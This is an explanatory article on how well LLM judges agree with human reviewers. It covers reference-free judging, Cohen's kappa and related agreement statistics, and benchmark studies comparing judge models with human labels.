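# Agreement between LLM judges and human reviewers, and the use of judging without reference answers

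## LLM judges, reference answers and Cohen's kappa

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of a model, sometimes its own. Developers of chatbots and other assistants use judges because reading answers by hand is slow and expensive. Before relying on a judge, they usually have both people and the judge label the same set of answers, called the validation sample, and measure how often the labels agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Whether a judge can replace human reviewers depends a good deal on how one interprets kappa and on how much information the judge had about the right answer.

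### What a judge does

The developer writes a prompt that contains the user's question, the assistant's response and a rubric, a short statement of what counts as a good answer. The judge model returns a verdict, often with a sentence or two of reasons. In an invented example from a university help desk, a student who missed an exam through illness asks how long she has to request a deferral. The assistant tells her to send the form to the registrar within five working days. Under the rubric, a response passes if it gives the correct deadline and names the office that takes the form. The judge returns "fail", with the reason that the deadline is two working days.

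*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested JAMN Bot, a working assistant for questions like this one. Instead of using a pass mark, three people and an LLM judge gave each response one score from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the policy documents support it) and another for correctness (whether it is accurate). The judge's prompt included three worked examples, one high, one middling and one low, to bring its use of the scale closer to that of the human reviewers.

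Pass/fail labels are the easiest to act on, and they force raters to decide about borderline answers. Ordered scores such as 0, 1 and 2 keep more detail, but raters need to agree on where a 1 ends and a 2 begins, and the people scoring JAMN Bot for correctness often disagreed about that boundary. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between pairwise comparison and scoring single answers. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems need 45 pairings per question. Scoring single answers avoids this, but it may miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model. Pairwise judging also needs a second response,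 and a live assistant normally produces only one.

Partly for that last reason, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) looked only at judges that score one response at a time. It compared five ways of instructing the judge, using five models and four benchmarks with expert grades. A single plain rubric came closest to the experts' grades, and splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, instead suggests a separate judge for each dimension of quality. The guide presents this as practical experience and gives no measured comparison, so the result from Dev and colleagues deserves more weight for open-ended answers.

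### What the judge gets to see

In the help-desk example, the judge was given the deadline of two working days. Developers differ in what information they give a judge.

Some judge prompts supply only the question, the response and a rubric, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. A general model has plenty of information about exam deferrals, but probably not the number of days that this university allows. If a response says five working days, the judge may well pass it because the figure sounds reasonable. The judge can still assess what is visible in the text, such as whether the response addresses the question, whether a student could follow it, and whether it contradicts itself.

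Other developers give the judge source passages. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds passages in a document collection and adds them to the model's prompt before it writes an answer. Farinas and colleagues gave the judge the same passages, so it scored groundedness against the material the assistant had used. The judge can look up a deferral deadline this way only if the search found the deferral policy. For two of the JAMN Bot test questions, the search did not return the section of the privacy policy that governed the request. A response can therefore be faithful to its passages and still be wrong or omit the rule that matters.

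The fullest version, called reference-based judging, includes a reference answer that a person has written or approved and that the developer takes as correct. The judge then only has to compare the five days in the response with the two days in the reference. The other two set-ups both count as reference-free judging, even though a judge given the right policy passage is far better placed than one without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references particularly for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge, and local deadlines are a clear example.

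Reference answers exist mostly in test sets. Farinas and colleagues wrote one by hand for each of their 43 test questions. Once an assistant is live, someone who knows the answer would have to write a reference for every new question users ask, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

Reference answers have problems besides cost. Anthropic points out that a question may have several correct answers, and that for research assistants the correct answer changes as the underlying documents change. A judge using a reference that gives last year's deadline will fail a response that gives this year's. Zheng and colleagues met the first problem with open-ended chat questions. Most of these had no reference answer, and older metrics that count the words a response shares with a reference were useless for them.

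*CARGO* (2026), a proposal for evaluating assistants in live use, explains why reusing stored answers to similar questions often fails to make up for missing reference answers. The nearest stored answer almost always addresses the same question about a different entity, such as another customer or order. The procedure carries over, but nearly every name, date and amount differs. A judge that treats such an answer as its reference will return a confident and wrong score. *CARGO* therefore uses the stored answer only as a model of the procedure, checks the facts against live context, and lets the evaluator abstain when the match is poor. *From Text to Voice* (2026) says that assistants that call software tools also often lack complete reference labels for a customer's own data.

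### Cohen's kappa

A team with a live assistant will therefore judge most answers without references, and needs other evidence that the verdicts can be trusted. Teams usually get this evidence by comparing the LLM judge's verdicts with those of people. Suppose a human reviewer and an LLM judge each label the same 100 answers.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer: pass** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
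| **Reviewer: fail** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They give the same label to 40 + 30 = 70 answers, so raw agreement, written p_o, is 0.70. Some of that would have happened anyway. Each rater passes 55% of the answers. If both kept to that rate but labelled independently of each other, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both fail it with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The sum, 0.505, is the chance agreement p_e. Cohen's kappa is

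κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

which here gives (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495 ≈ 0.39.

Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explains the fraction as the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters reached. In the table, chance accounts for agreement on 50.5 of the 100 answers, and the reviewer and the judge reached 19.5 of the remaining 49.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

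The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page, has a neat example of why the correction matters. Observer A answers "no" in 80 cases out of 100. Observer C answers "no" every time, without regard to the case. The two agree on 80 cases, yet kappa is exactly 0. The counterpart here would be a judge that passes everything: if reviewers pass 80% of an assistant's answers, that judge agrees with them 80% of the time and has detected nothing. (Kappa also depends on the base rate, the share of answers in the sample that really are good, so the same judge can earn different kappas on different samples.)

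Kappa measures how much two raters agree, not whether they are right. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If the reviewer and the judge both wrongly believe that the deadline is five working days, they agree perfectly, but the student still misses the real deadline.

Kappa is also not very precise at the sample sizes people tend to use. The York formula gives its standard error as the square root of p_o(1 − p_o)/n, divided by 1 − p_e, where n is the number of answers. For the table above, the standard error is about 0.09 and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.21 to 0.58. A hundred labelled answers are enough to show that this judge does better than chance, but not to estimate precisely how much better.

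Weighted kappa is used for ordered scores and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In a York example, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients on a four-step scale, and their ratings gave a kappa of 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Farinas and colleagues used linear weights for their judge, while *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used quadratic weights for one of its three scores, so any comparison of the two sets of figures should note the difference.

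Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Studies with more raters often use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa takes the share of agreeing pairs among all the raters' labels and corrects it for the chance agreement expected from their pooled label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it allows any number of raters, missing labels and partial credit for near misses.

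These coefficients can differ considerably on the same data. Farinas and colleagues report an alpha of 0.69, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and an average linear-weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.60 for the correctness scores that the three human raters gave JAMN Bot. Fleiss' kappa is the lowest because it counts any difference between ratings, even 1 versus 2, as full disagreement.

### What counts as a good kappa

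Most papers translate their kappas into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Poor | below zero |

The bands are conventions. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted the same patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg. Their kappa was 0.208, which falls in the gap between the bands for "slight" and "fair".

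Later users have relabelled the scale or applied it loosely. The York page calls the top two bands "good" and "very good" and merges "slight" into "poor", so a kappa of 0.15 is "slight" in the 1977 table but "poor" on the York page. Farinas and colleagues call a kappa of 0.400 between judge and humans "moderate", where the 1977 table has "fair". The York page also cautions that how much agreement is enough depends on what the assessment is for. A kappa of 0.39 might be enough to detect that last week's update made an assistant worse, but far too low to decide which individual students received wrong advice.

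For this reason, many studies don't use the adjectives and instead compare the judge's kappa with human–human agreement, the kappa that two people reach on the same items. Researchers disagree about how well judges do on this comparison. One group finds that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as Zheng and colleagues also concluded in 2023. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and an LLM judge decided whether responses broke a given rule, and kappa was 0.71 between judge and humans against 0.76 between humans. *DeepSurvey* (2026), on machine-written literature surveys, reports 0.65 against 0.70. Sceptics reply that raw agreement, the figure people tend to quote, hides how weakly many judges separate good answers from bad. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judge models, raw agreement on the chat questions of MT-Bench exceeded kappa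 by 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. The best judge had a raw agreement of 0.849 but a kappa of only 0.511. The *EUDAIMONIA* judge had nearly the same raw agreement, 0.867, but its kappa was 0.71 because chance agreement was lower, about 0.54 against 0.69.

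## What a low kappa can and cannot show

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater passes an answer, so two judges can match their reviewers equally often and have very different kappas. Statisticians have argued for more than thirty years about whether this is a flaw in kappa or the reason to use it.

### The base-rate effect

Suppose a reviewer and a judge label two samples of 100 answers and give the same label to 86 answers in each. In the first sample, each of them passes 50 answers, and in the second, each passes 90.

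| | Both pass | Only reviewer passes | Only judge passes | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each passes 50%** | 43 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| **Each passes 90%** | 83 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Two raters who each passed 90 of 100 answers at random would agree on about 82 of them. The actual raters could agree on at most 18 more than that, and here they agreed on 4 more.

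Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this a paradox in 1990, since raw agreement can be high and kappa low merely because the totals are lopsided. In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed ways to measure the lopsidedness. Their prevalence index is the share of answers that both raters pass minus the share that both fail, which is 0 in the first sample and 0.80 in the second. Their bias index, which the online notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* also define, is the difference between the two raters' pass rates. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin also adjusted kappa for both kinds of imbalance. With two labels, the adjusted figure is 2p_o − 1, or 0.72 in both samples. This is only raw agreement on another scale, so a judge that passes everything would still score 0.80 against a reviewer who passes 90%.

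Defenders of kappa reply that the drop from 0.72 to 0.22 reflects a real difference. In the first sample, the judge failed 43 of the 50 answers that the reviewer failed. In the second, it failed 3 of 10, when failing answers at random at the same rate would have caught one on average. A developer who wants the judge to find wrong answers learns more from the kappa of 0.22 than from the 86% agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They think critics have exaggerated the problem, partly because any reasonable measure has to depend on both the raw agreement and the base rate.

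The reply works for the labels in one sample, but it doesn't make kappa a fixed property of a judge. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out how kappa moves with the base rate while the raters' error rates stay the same. If the reviewer is always right, and the judge correctly labels a share s of the good answers and the same share of the bad ones, his formula reduces to

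κ = (2s − 1)P(1 − P) / [(2s − 1)P(1 − P) + (1 − s)/2]

where P is the share of good answers. For s = 0.86, kappa is 0.72 when half the answers are good, 0.48 when 90% are good and 0.09 when 99% are good. Raw agreement is 86% throughout. A team that improved its assistant from 50% good answers to 90% would see the judge's kappa fall by a third without any change in the judge.

On a sample with 90% good answers, this judge (κ = 0.48) catches 86% of the bad ones, while the judge in the second row of the table (κ = 0.22) catches 30%. Their raw agreement is identical, so kappa is a better guide than raw agreement when two judges label the same sample. Kappa is a much poorer guide when the samples have different base rates.

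### Criteria that almost every answer meets

Rubrics with many criteria almost always produce some skewed samples, because some criteria are easy. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested their open-source software for rubric-based judging on student answers to four college chemistry questions. Human graders had marked the answers against 27 yes/no criteria. In one run, the judge (Gemini-3-Flash, shown five marked examples per criterion) agreed with the graders on 81.0% of 819 decisions, with a kappa of 0.593. Each criterion had only about 30 answers. On three criteria, the judge matched the graders on 27 of 29 answers, but the kappas differed widely.

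| Criterion | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes half-filled orbitals correctly | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.613 to 1.000 |
| Mentions a fixed mass of one element | 93.1% | 0.473 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
| States that elements combine into compounds | 93.1% | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.000 |

On the last criterion, the graders failed two answers and the judge failed none, so kappa had to be 0. If the judge had failed one of those two answers, kappa would have been 0.65. Two missed answers are too few to show how the judge would handle bad answers in general. Rao and Callison-Burch also found a kappa of 0, despite 89.7% raw agreement, on another criterion that nearly all students met.

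Other low kappas in the same data do point to a problem. For the criterion on whether whole-number ratios imply indivisible units, the judge disagreed with the graders on 12 of 29 answers, and kappa was 0.028. For a criterion on partly explaining ionization energy, raw agreement was 15.6% and kappa was −0.385, because the judge repeatedly gave credit for partial explanations that the graders had not accepted. A developer could fix that by rewriting the criterion. The kappas of 0.000 and 0.028 alone would give no reason to treat those two criteria differently.

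Pooling the criteria hides most of this. The pooled kappa is 0.593, while the plain average of the 27 separate kappas is about 0.52. The pooled figure is higher partly because a judge can get a positive pooled kappa just by passing the criteria that students usually meet and failing the ones they usually miss, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one on any single criterion.

### Gwet's AC1

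Gwet proposed a new coefficient, AC1, to handle skewed samples. He reasoned that agreement by chance happens only when at least one rater guesses, and that raters guess on only some items. He modelled a guess as a coin flip, which leads to agreement half the time. He took the share of items that involve guessing to be 4q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' pass rates. Chance agreement is then 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1.

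In Gwet's example, two raters sorted 125 people as positive or negative. Both raters called 118 people positive, and they disagreed about the other 7. Raw agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but kappa is slightly below zero. So is Scott's pi, a similar statistic that uses the average of the two raters' label frequencies. Gwet thinks it is sensible to conclude that reliability is high. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a 2013 study of personality-disorder diagnoses that he co-wrote, recommends AC1 on similar grounds. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, and the pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565, had an AC1 of 0.757.

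Kappa was meant to correct raw agreement, yet the study treats AC1's consistency with raw agreement as an advantage. Vach and Gerke point out that 2q(1 − q) is the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate q disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given raw agreement it rises as the sample becomes more skewed. In the two samples above with 86% agreement, AC1 is 0.72 and 0.83, which reverses kappa's order.

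They also consider two raters who each pass 90% of cases and never fail the same one. These raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. A judge that passes everything would get an AC1 of 0.89 against a reviewer who passes 90%. Gwet's data on 125 people have the same weakness, since the raters gave seven negative labels in total, each to a different person.

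Gwet is right that careful raters don't label at random, and kappa's chance term is a benchmark rather than a description of how they work. But AC1 is a poor choice for a team that needs its judge to find bad answers, because it can be high when the judge finds none. The Landis and Koch bands for kappa also shouldn't be applied to AC1. The 2013 study did so, and moved its pair's agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". Both Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* reject this practice.

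### Lenient and strict judges

In the 86% samples, the reviewer and the judge had the same pass rate, but often one of them is more lenient. Kappa can then be higher for a judge whose pass rate is further from the reviewer's, even when agreement is the same. Feinstein and Cicchetti counted this as a second paradox. For example, suppose a reviewer passes 60 of 100 answers and two judges each agree with her on 60. The lenient judge passes 70 answers and has a kappa of 0.13, while the strict judge passes only 30 and has a kappa of 0.26.

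The result looks less odd when we split the answers by the reviewer's label. The lenient judge passes 75% of the answers she passed and 62.5% of those she failed, so its verdict is a weak predictor of hers. The strict judge passes 42% of the first group and 12.5% of the second. Its threshold is far too harsh, but it better separates the answers she passed from those she failed, and a developer may be able to correct the threshold by changing the rubric.

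Comparing kappa with phi, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels, can show how much a difference in leniency lowers kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that the two are equal when both raters pass the same share of answers, and that kappa is otherwise closer to zero. The strict judge has a phi of 0.31 and a kappa of 0.26. In the paper's example, where the reviewer passes 50% and the judge 60%, phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400. A ten-point difference in leniency barely separates the two coefficients, so it is easier to see by comparing the pass rates directly. Neither coefficient shows which rater is more lenient, because swapping the number of answers that only the judge passed with the number that only the reviewer passed leaves both unchanged.

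Papers sometimes report several correlations next to kappa, but on pass/fail labels Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. Phi is Pearson's r on two-valued data, and the Matthews formula is identical for such data. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, and ranking two-valued data only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which doesn't affect the correlation.

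Kendall's tau-b is calculated from pairs of answers. In the earlier table of 100 answers, where both raters passed 40 and both failed 30, the raters put 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs in the same order and 15 × 15 = 225 in opposite orders. Each rater passed one answer and failed the other in 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs. Tau-b is (1,200 − 225) / 2,475 ≈ 0.39. The other four coefficients have the same value, and kappa does too because both raters passed 55 answers. Five matching coefficients in a results table would therefore count as only one piece of evidence.

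Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also nearly equal on pass/fail labels when there are several judges. For three judges, 100 answers and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, they differ by about 0.001. The large gap between the two in the JAMN Bot study arose on a 0-to-2 scale, where this near-equality does not hold.

Rao and Callison-Burch also surveyed how 24 papers on LLM judges report agreement. Most of the papers that reported several correlations computed them on graded scores, where the coefficients do differ, so redundant coefficients are more a risk for future work than a common error in the surveyed papers. More worryingly, they found that papers treat ties, refusals and unusable outputs differently and almost never explain why.

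### Ordered scores

The formula for weighted kappa, the version for ordered scores, is

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average penalty observed (1 for a one-point disagreement, and 2 or 4 for a two-point one with linear or quadratic weights) and D_e is the average penalty expected if the raters kept their score frequencies but scored independently.

Two hypothetical judges each score 100 answers and give the same score as the reviewer on 64 of them. Each judge, like the reviewer, gives 20 zeros, 30 ones and 50 twos.

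| | One point apart | Two points apart | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 32 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| **Judge B** | 12 | 24 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Judge A's errors are mostly near misses, while Judge B often gives a 2 where the reviewer gives a 0, or the reverse. Unweighted kappa treats both kinds of error the same. Quadratic weights penalize near misses the least, which suits a study of broad quality but is less suitable for evaluating an assistant if a 1 means "leaves out the deadline" and a 2 means "correct".

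A weighted kappa can also be high when exact agreement is low. In a second test, Rao and Callison-Burch had the same judge model score 100 chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, it matched the reference labels 87.0% of the time, with an unweighted kappa of 0.642. On four ordered criteria, it matched the labels exactly 38% to 58% of the time and came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. One of these, naturalness, had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.719. This is higher than the kappa for factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that the judge is better at scoring naturalness, because only the naturalness kappa is weighted. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the test is more useful for illustrating how weighting affects kappa than for measuring agreement with people.

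### Ties and abstentions

Some prompts allow a judge to answer that it cannot assess a response, and human reviewers may do the same. Whoever computes kappa must first decide how to treat these abstentions. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example in which each rater passes 45 of 100 answers, fails 35 and abstains on 20.

| Treatment of abstentions | Answers counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
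|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count them as fails | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep them as a third label | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Each way of handling abstentions measures something different. Kappa calculated without abstentions measures agreement only on the answers that both raters labeled. The result extends to the other answers only if abstaining is unrelated to difficulty, which seems unlikely because raters abstain most when they lack information. A judge could raise this version of kappa by abstaining on every hard case. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore don't consider a kappa of 0.7 with 40% abstentions comparable to a kappa of 0.7 with 5% abstentions.

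Counting abstentions as fails may be right for an assistant that sends every doubtful answer to a person, because an abstention and a fail then have the same consequence. However, it hides whether the judge found an error or had too little information to decide. A third label, "cannot assess", preserves that distinction, but kappa then treats a disagreement between pass and fail as no worse than one between pass and "cannot assess" unless the developer sets weights.

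Ties in pairwise comparisons require the same choice. Zheng and colleagues reported their judges' agreement with people both with and without ties, so readers can see how much the figure depends on that choice.

### How precise kappa is

The table gives the approximate half-width of a 95% confidence interval for three kappas. In the first two rows, both raters pass half of the answers, and in the third, both pass 90%.

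| | 20 answers | 100 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **κ = 0.72, pass rate 50%** | ±0.30 | ±0.14 | ±0.06 |
| **κ = 0.60, pass rate 50%** | ±0.35 | ±0.16 | ±0.07 |
| **κ = 0.22, pass rate 90%** | ±0.63 | ±0.28 | ±0.13 |

With 20 answers, a kappa of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95, which is "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. With 100 answers, the range is 0.44 to 0.76. The interval is about twice as wide on the skewed sample as in the 0.72 row, although raw agreement is 86% in both. This is because kappa on the skewed sample depends heavily on a few bad answers, and a random sample of 20 would contain only about two. Adding more answers that the team expects to fail would narrow the interval, but it would also change the base rate and therefore kappa.

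These widths come from the full large-sample formula for kappa's standard error. The shorter York formula gives the same result in the first two rows, but on the skewed sample with 100 answers it gives ±0.38 instead of ±0.28. Even the full formula is only approximate at 20 answers. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss used simulations to show that weighted kappa and its standard error require 20 to 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. That is the minimum for valid use of the statistic, and the resulting interval may still be too wide to be useful.

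The intervals from the chemistry data have similar widths. One criterion with 31 answers had a kappa of 0.471, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.839. In a separate run, the 186 decisions on one question had a kappa of 0.492, with an interval from 0.380 to 0.604, and the full 819 decisions had a kappa of 0.587, with an interval from 0.531 to 0.643. Rao and Callison-Burch computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats, and recalculating kappa each time.

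A bootstrap interval can be misleadingly narrow when the judge gives every answer the same verdict. On the compounds criterion, the judge passed all 29 answers, so no resample could produce a kappa other than zero, and the interval ran from 0.000 to 0.000. In the larger samples, each student's answer contributed several decisions, and a judge that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong at once. Resampling single decisions then makes the interval too narrow, and Rao and Callison-Burch advise resampling whole answers instead.

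### What to read beside kappa

A reader first needs to know the scale, including any weights and how ties and abstentions were handled, because these determine which statistic was calculated. The reader then needs the sample size, counted in separate answers rather than criterion decisions.

The most useful thing to report alongside kappa is the confusion matrix, which counts how often each reviewer label occurred with each judge label. For pass/fail labels, it has four counts. Readers can use them to calculate the raw agreement, both raters' label frequencies, the judge's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of good answers it passes and of bad answers it fails), and an approximate interval for kappa. They can't recover any of these from kappa alone. For example, kappa is 0.22 both for the judge that agreed with its reviewer on 86% of answers when both passed 90%, and for a judge that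 agrees on 61% when both pass half. The first judge passes 70% of the bad answers and fails about 8% of the good ones, while the second passes 39% of the bad answers and fails 39% of the good ones.

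## Benchmark studies of judges against human labels

The claim that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which reported raw agreement. Most later studies correct for agreement expected by chance, and the agreement they report ranges from weak to nearly perfect.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, covering eight kinds of request such as writing, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as a chat assistant. They gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, each in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

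| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 and an expert, first question** | 85% | 66% |
| **Two experts, first question** | 81% | 63% |
| **GPT-4 and an expert, follow-up** | 85% | 66% |
| **Two experts, follow-up** | 82% | 67% |
| **Random guessing** | 50% | 33% |

The well-known result that agreement is over 80% and "on par" with human experts comes from the first column. For the first question, that column covers 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and an expert's vote. In most of the remaining comparisons, either GPT-4 or the expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

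Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. The same study used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84%. But Claude-v1 changed its verdict far more often when the order of the answers changed, and those verdicts counted as ties, so this calculation excluded them. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 64% of the time and Claude-v1 53%.

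The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on about 70% of non-tied votes when the two models were closely matched, and on nearly all of them when one was much better. The overall 85% is an average over both kinds of pair.

The judge is also hard to compare exactly with a human expert, because measuring agreement between pairs of raters can favour the judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared each rater with the majority vote. On first questions without ties, a single expert matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%. With ties, the gap widened to 81% against 67%. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.

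### Two studies from 2024

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose a task on which people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and LLM judges with access to reference answers marked each response correct or incorrect. Human reviewers agreed with their majority vote 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96.

The thirteen judges were eleven language models and two string-matching rules. Only GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had a pi in the high 0.80s, and the best of them was 0.08 below the human reviewers. The smaller Llama-3 8B had a raw agreement well above 80% but a pi of only 0.59. Even judges with more than 90% raw agreement could give a model an overall score that was off by more than 10 points. When pi was above 0.80, the error was at most about 5 points.

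One of the string-matching rules checked whether the response contained a reference answer. Its pi was only 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. A judge can misgrade many individual answers and still put the models in the right order if it is about equally too strict with all of them.

JUDGE-BENCH, a collection by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, covers a much wider range of work, with 20 language-processing tasks. They ran 11 models on these tasks and found large differences between judges and between tasks. *Reliability without Validity* cites their advice to check a judge against human labels for a task before using it on that task.

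### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity*, from June 2026, is the largest of these studies, with about 541,000 judgments by 21 models from nine providers. It used three sets of paired answers. (JudgeBench, in the table, is a different dataset from JUDGE-BENCH.)

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | 2,391 | Which answer an expert preferred | 0.788 to 0.851 | 0.376 to 0.511 |
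| **JudgeBench** | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.645 to 0.964 | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| **RewardBench** | 2,981 | Which answer the benchmark lists as better | 0.829 to 0.956 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge by kappa on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best by kappa on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.875 and a raw agreement of 0.956.

Newer models are much better at recognising correct answers, but their agreement with the MT-Bench experts has barely improved. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, it was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 respectively.

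Human disagreement probably explains most of this. The vote counts that Zheng and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of kappa with ties included, assuming the experts preferred the first and second answers equally often. Kappa between two experts is about 0.43 on first questions and 0.49 on follow-ups. Between GPT-4 and an expert, it is about 0.48 on both. So the judges of 2026 agree with the experts roughly as well as the experts agree with each other, and about as well as GPT-4 did three years earlier. A kappa of 0.45 on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge is poor.

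A judge's rank on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third to thirteenth. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or second on all three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was never below fourth.

Some of the movement is noise, since neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, while the 95% interval for each kappa is about ±0.03 even if all votes are treated as independent. The audit gives no intervals. But the fall of Llama 3.3 70B is too large to be noise. Its raw agreement on JudgeBench was 66%, where guessing would get about half the pairs right.

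To compare the models on equal terms, the audit switched off their built-in reasoning or cut it to a minimum. Judges that reason before answering might do better, particularly on the maths and coding questions in JudgeBench.

### Why kappa is so far below raw agreement on MT-Bench

The audit puts the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench down to chance agreement. We can test that explanation, because the formula for kappa fixes how large the gap should be:

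p_o − κ = p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

When both raters use two labels equally often, p_e is 0.5 and the gap is 1 − p_o. The next table applies this to the average raw agreement of the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Expected gap, two balanced labels | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | 0.91 | 9 points | 10 points |
| **JudgeBench** | 0.79 | 21 points | 24 points |
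| **MT-Bench** | 0.83 | 17 points | 39 points |

Chance correction accounts for nearly all of the gap on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but for less than half of it on MT-Bench.

The audit's raw agreement and kappa for MT-Bench don't match because they cover different sets of answers. The raw agreement of 0.85 leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. The kappa of 0.48 almost certainly includes ties, since the paper describes MT-Bench as a task with three labels and a chance agreement of about one third. At that level of chance agreement, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78. With ties left out of both figures, kappa would be about 0.70.

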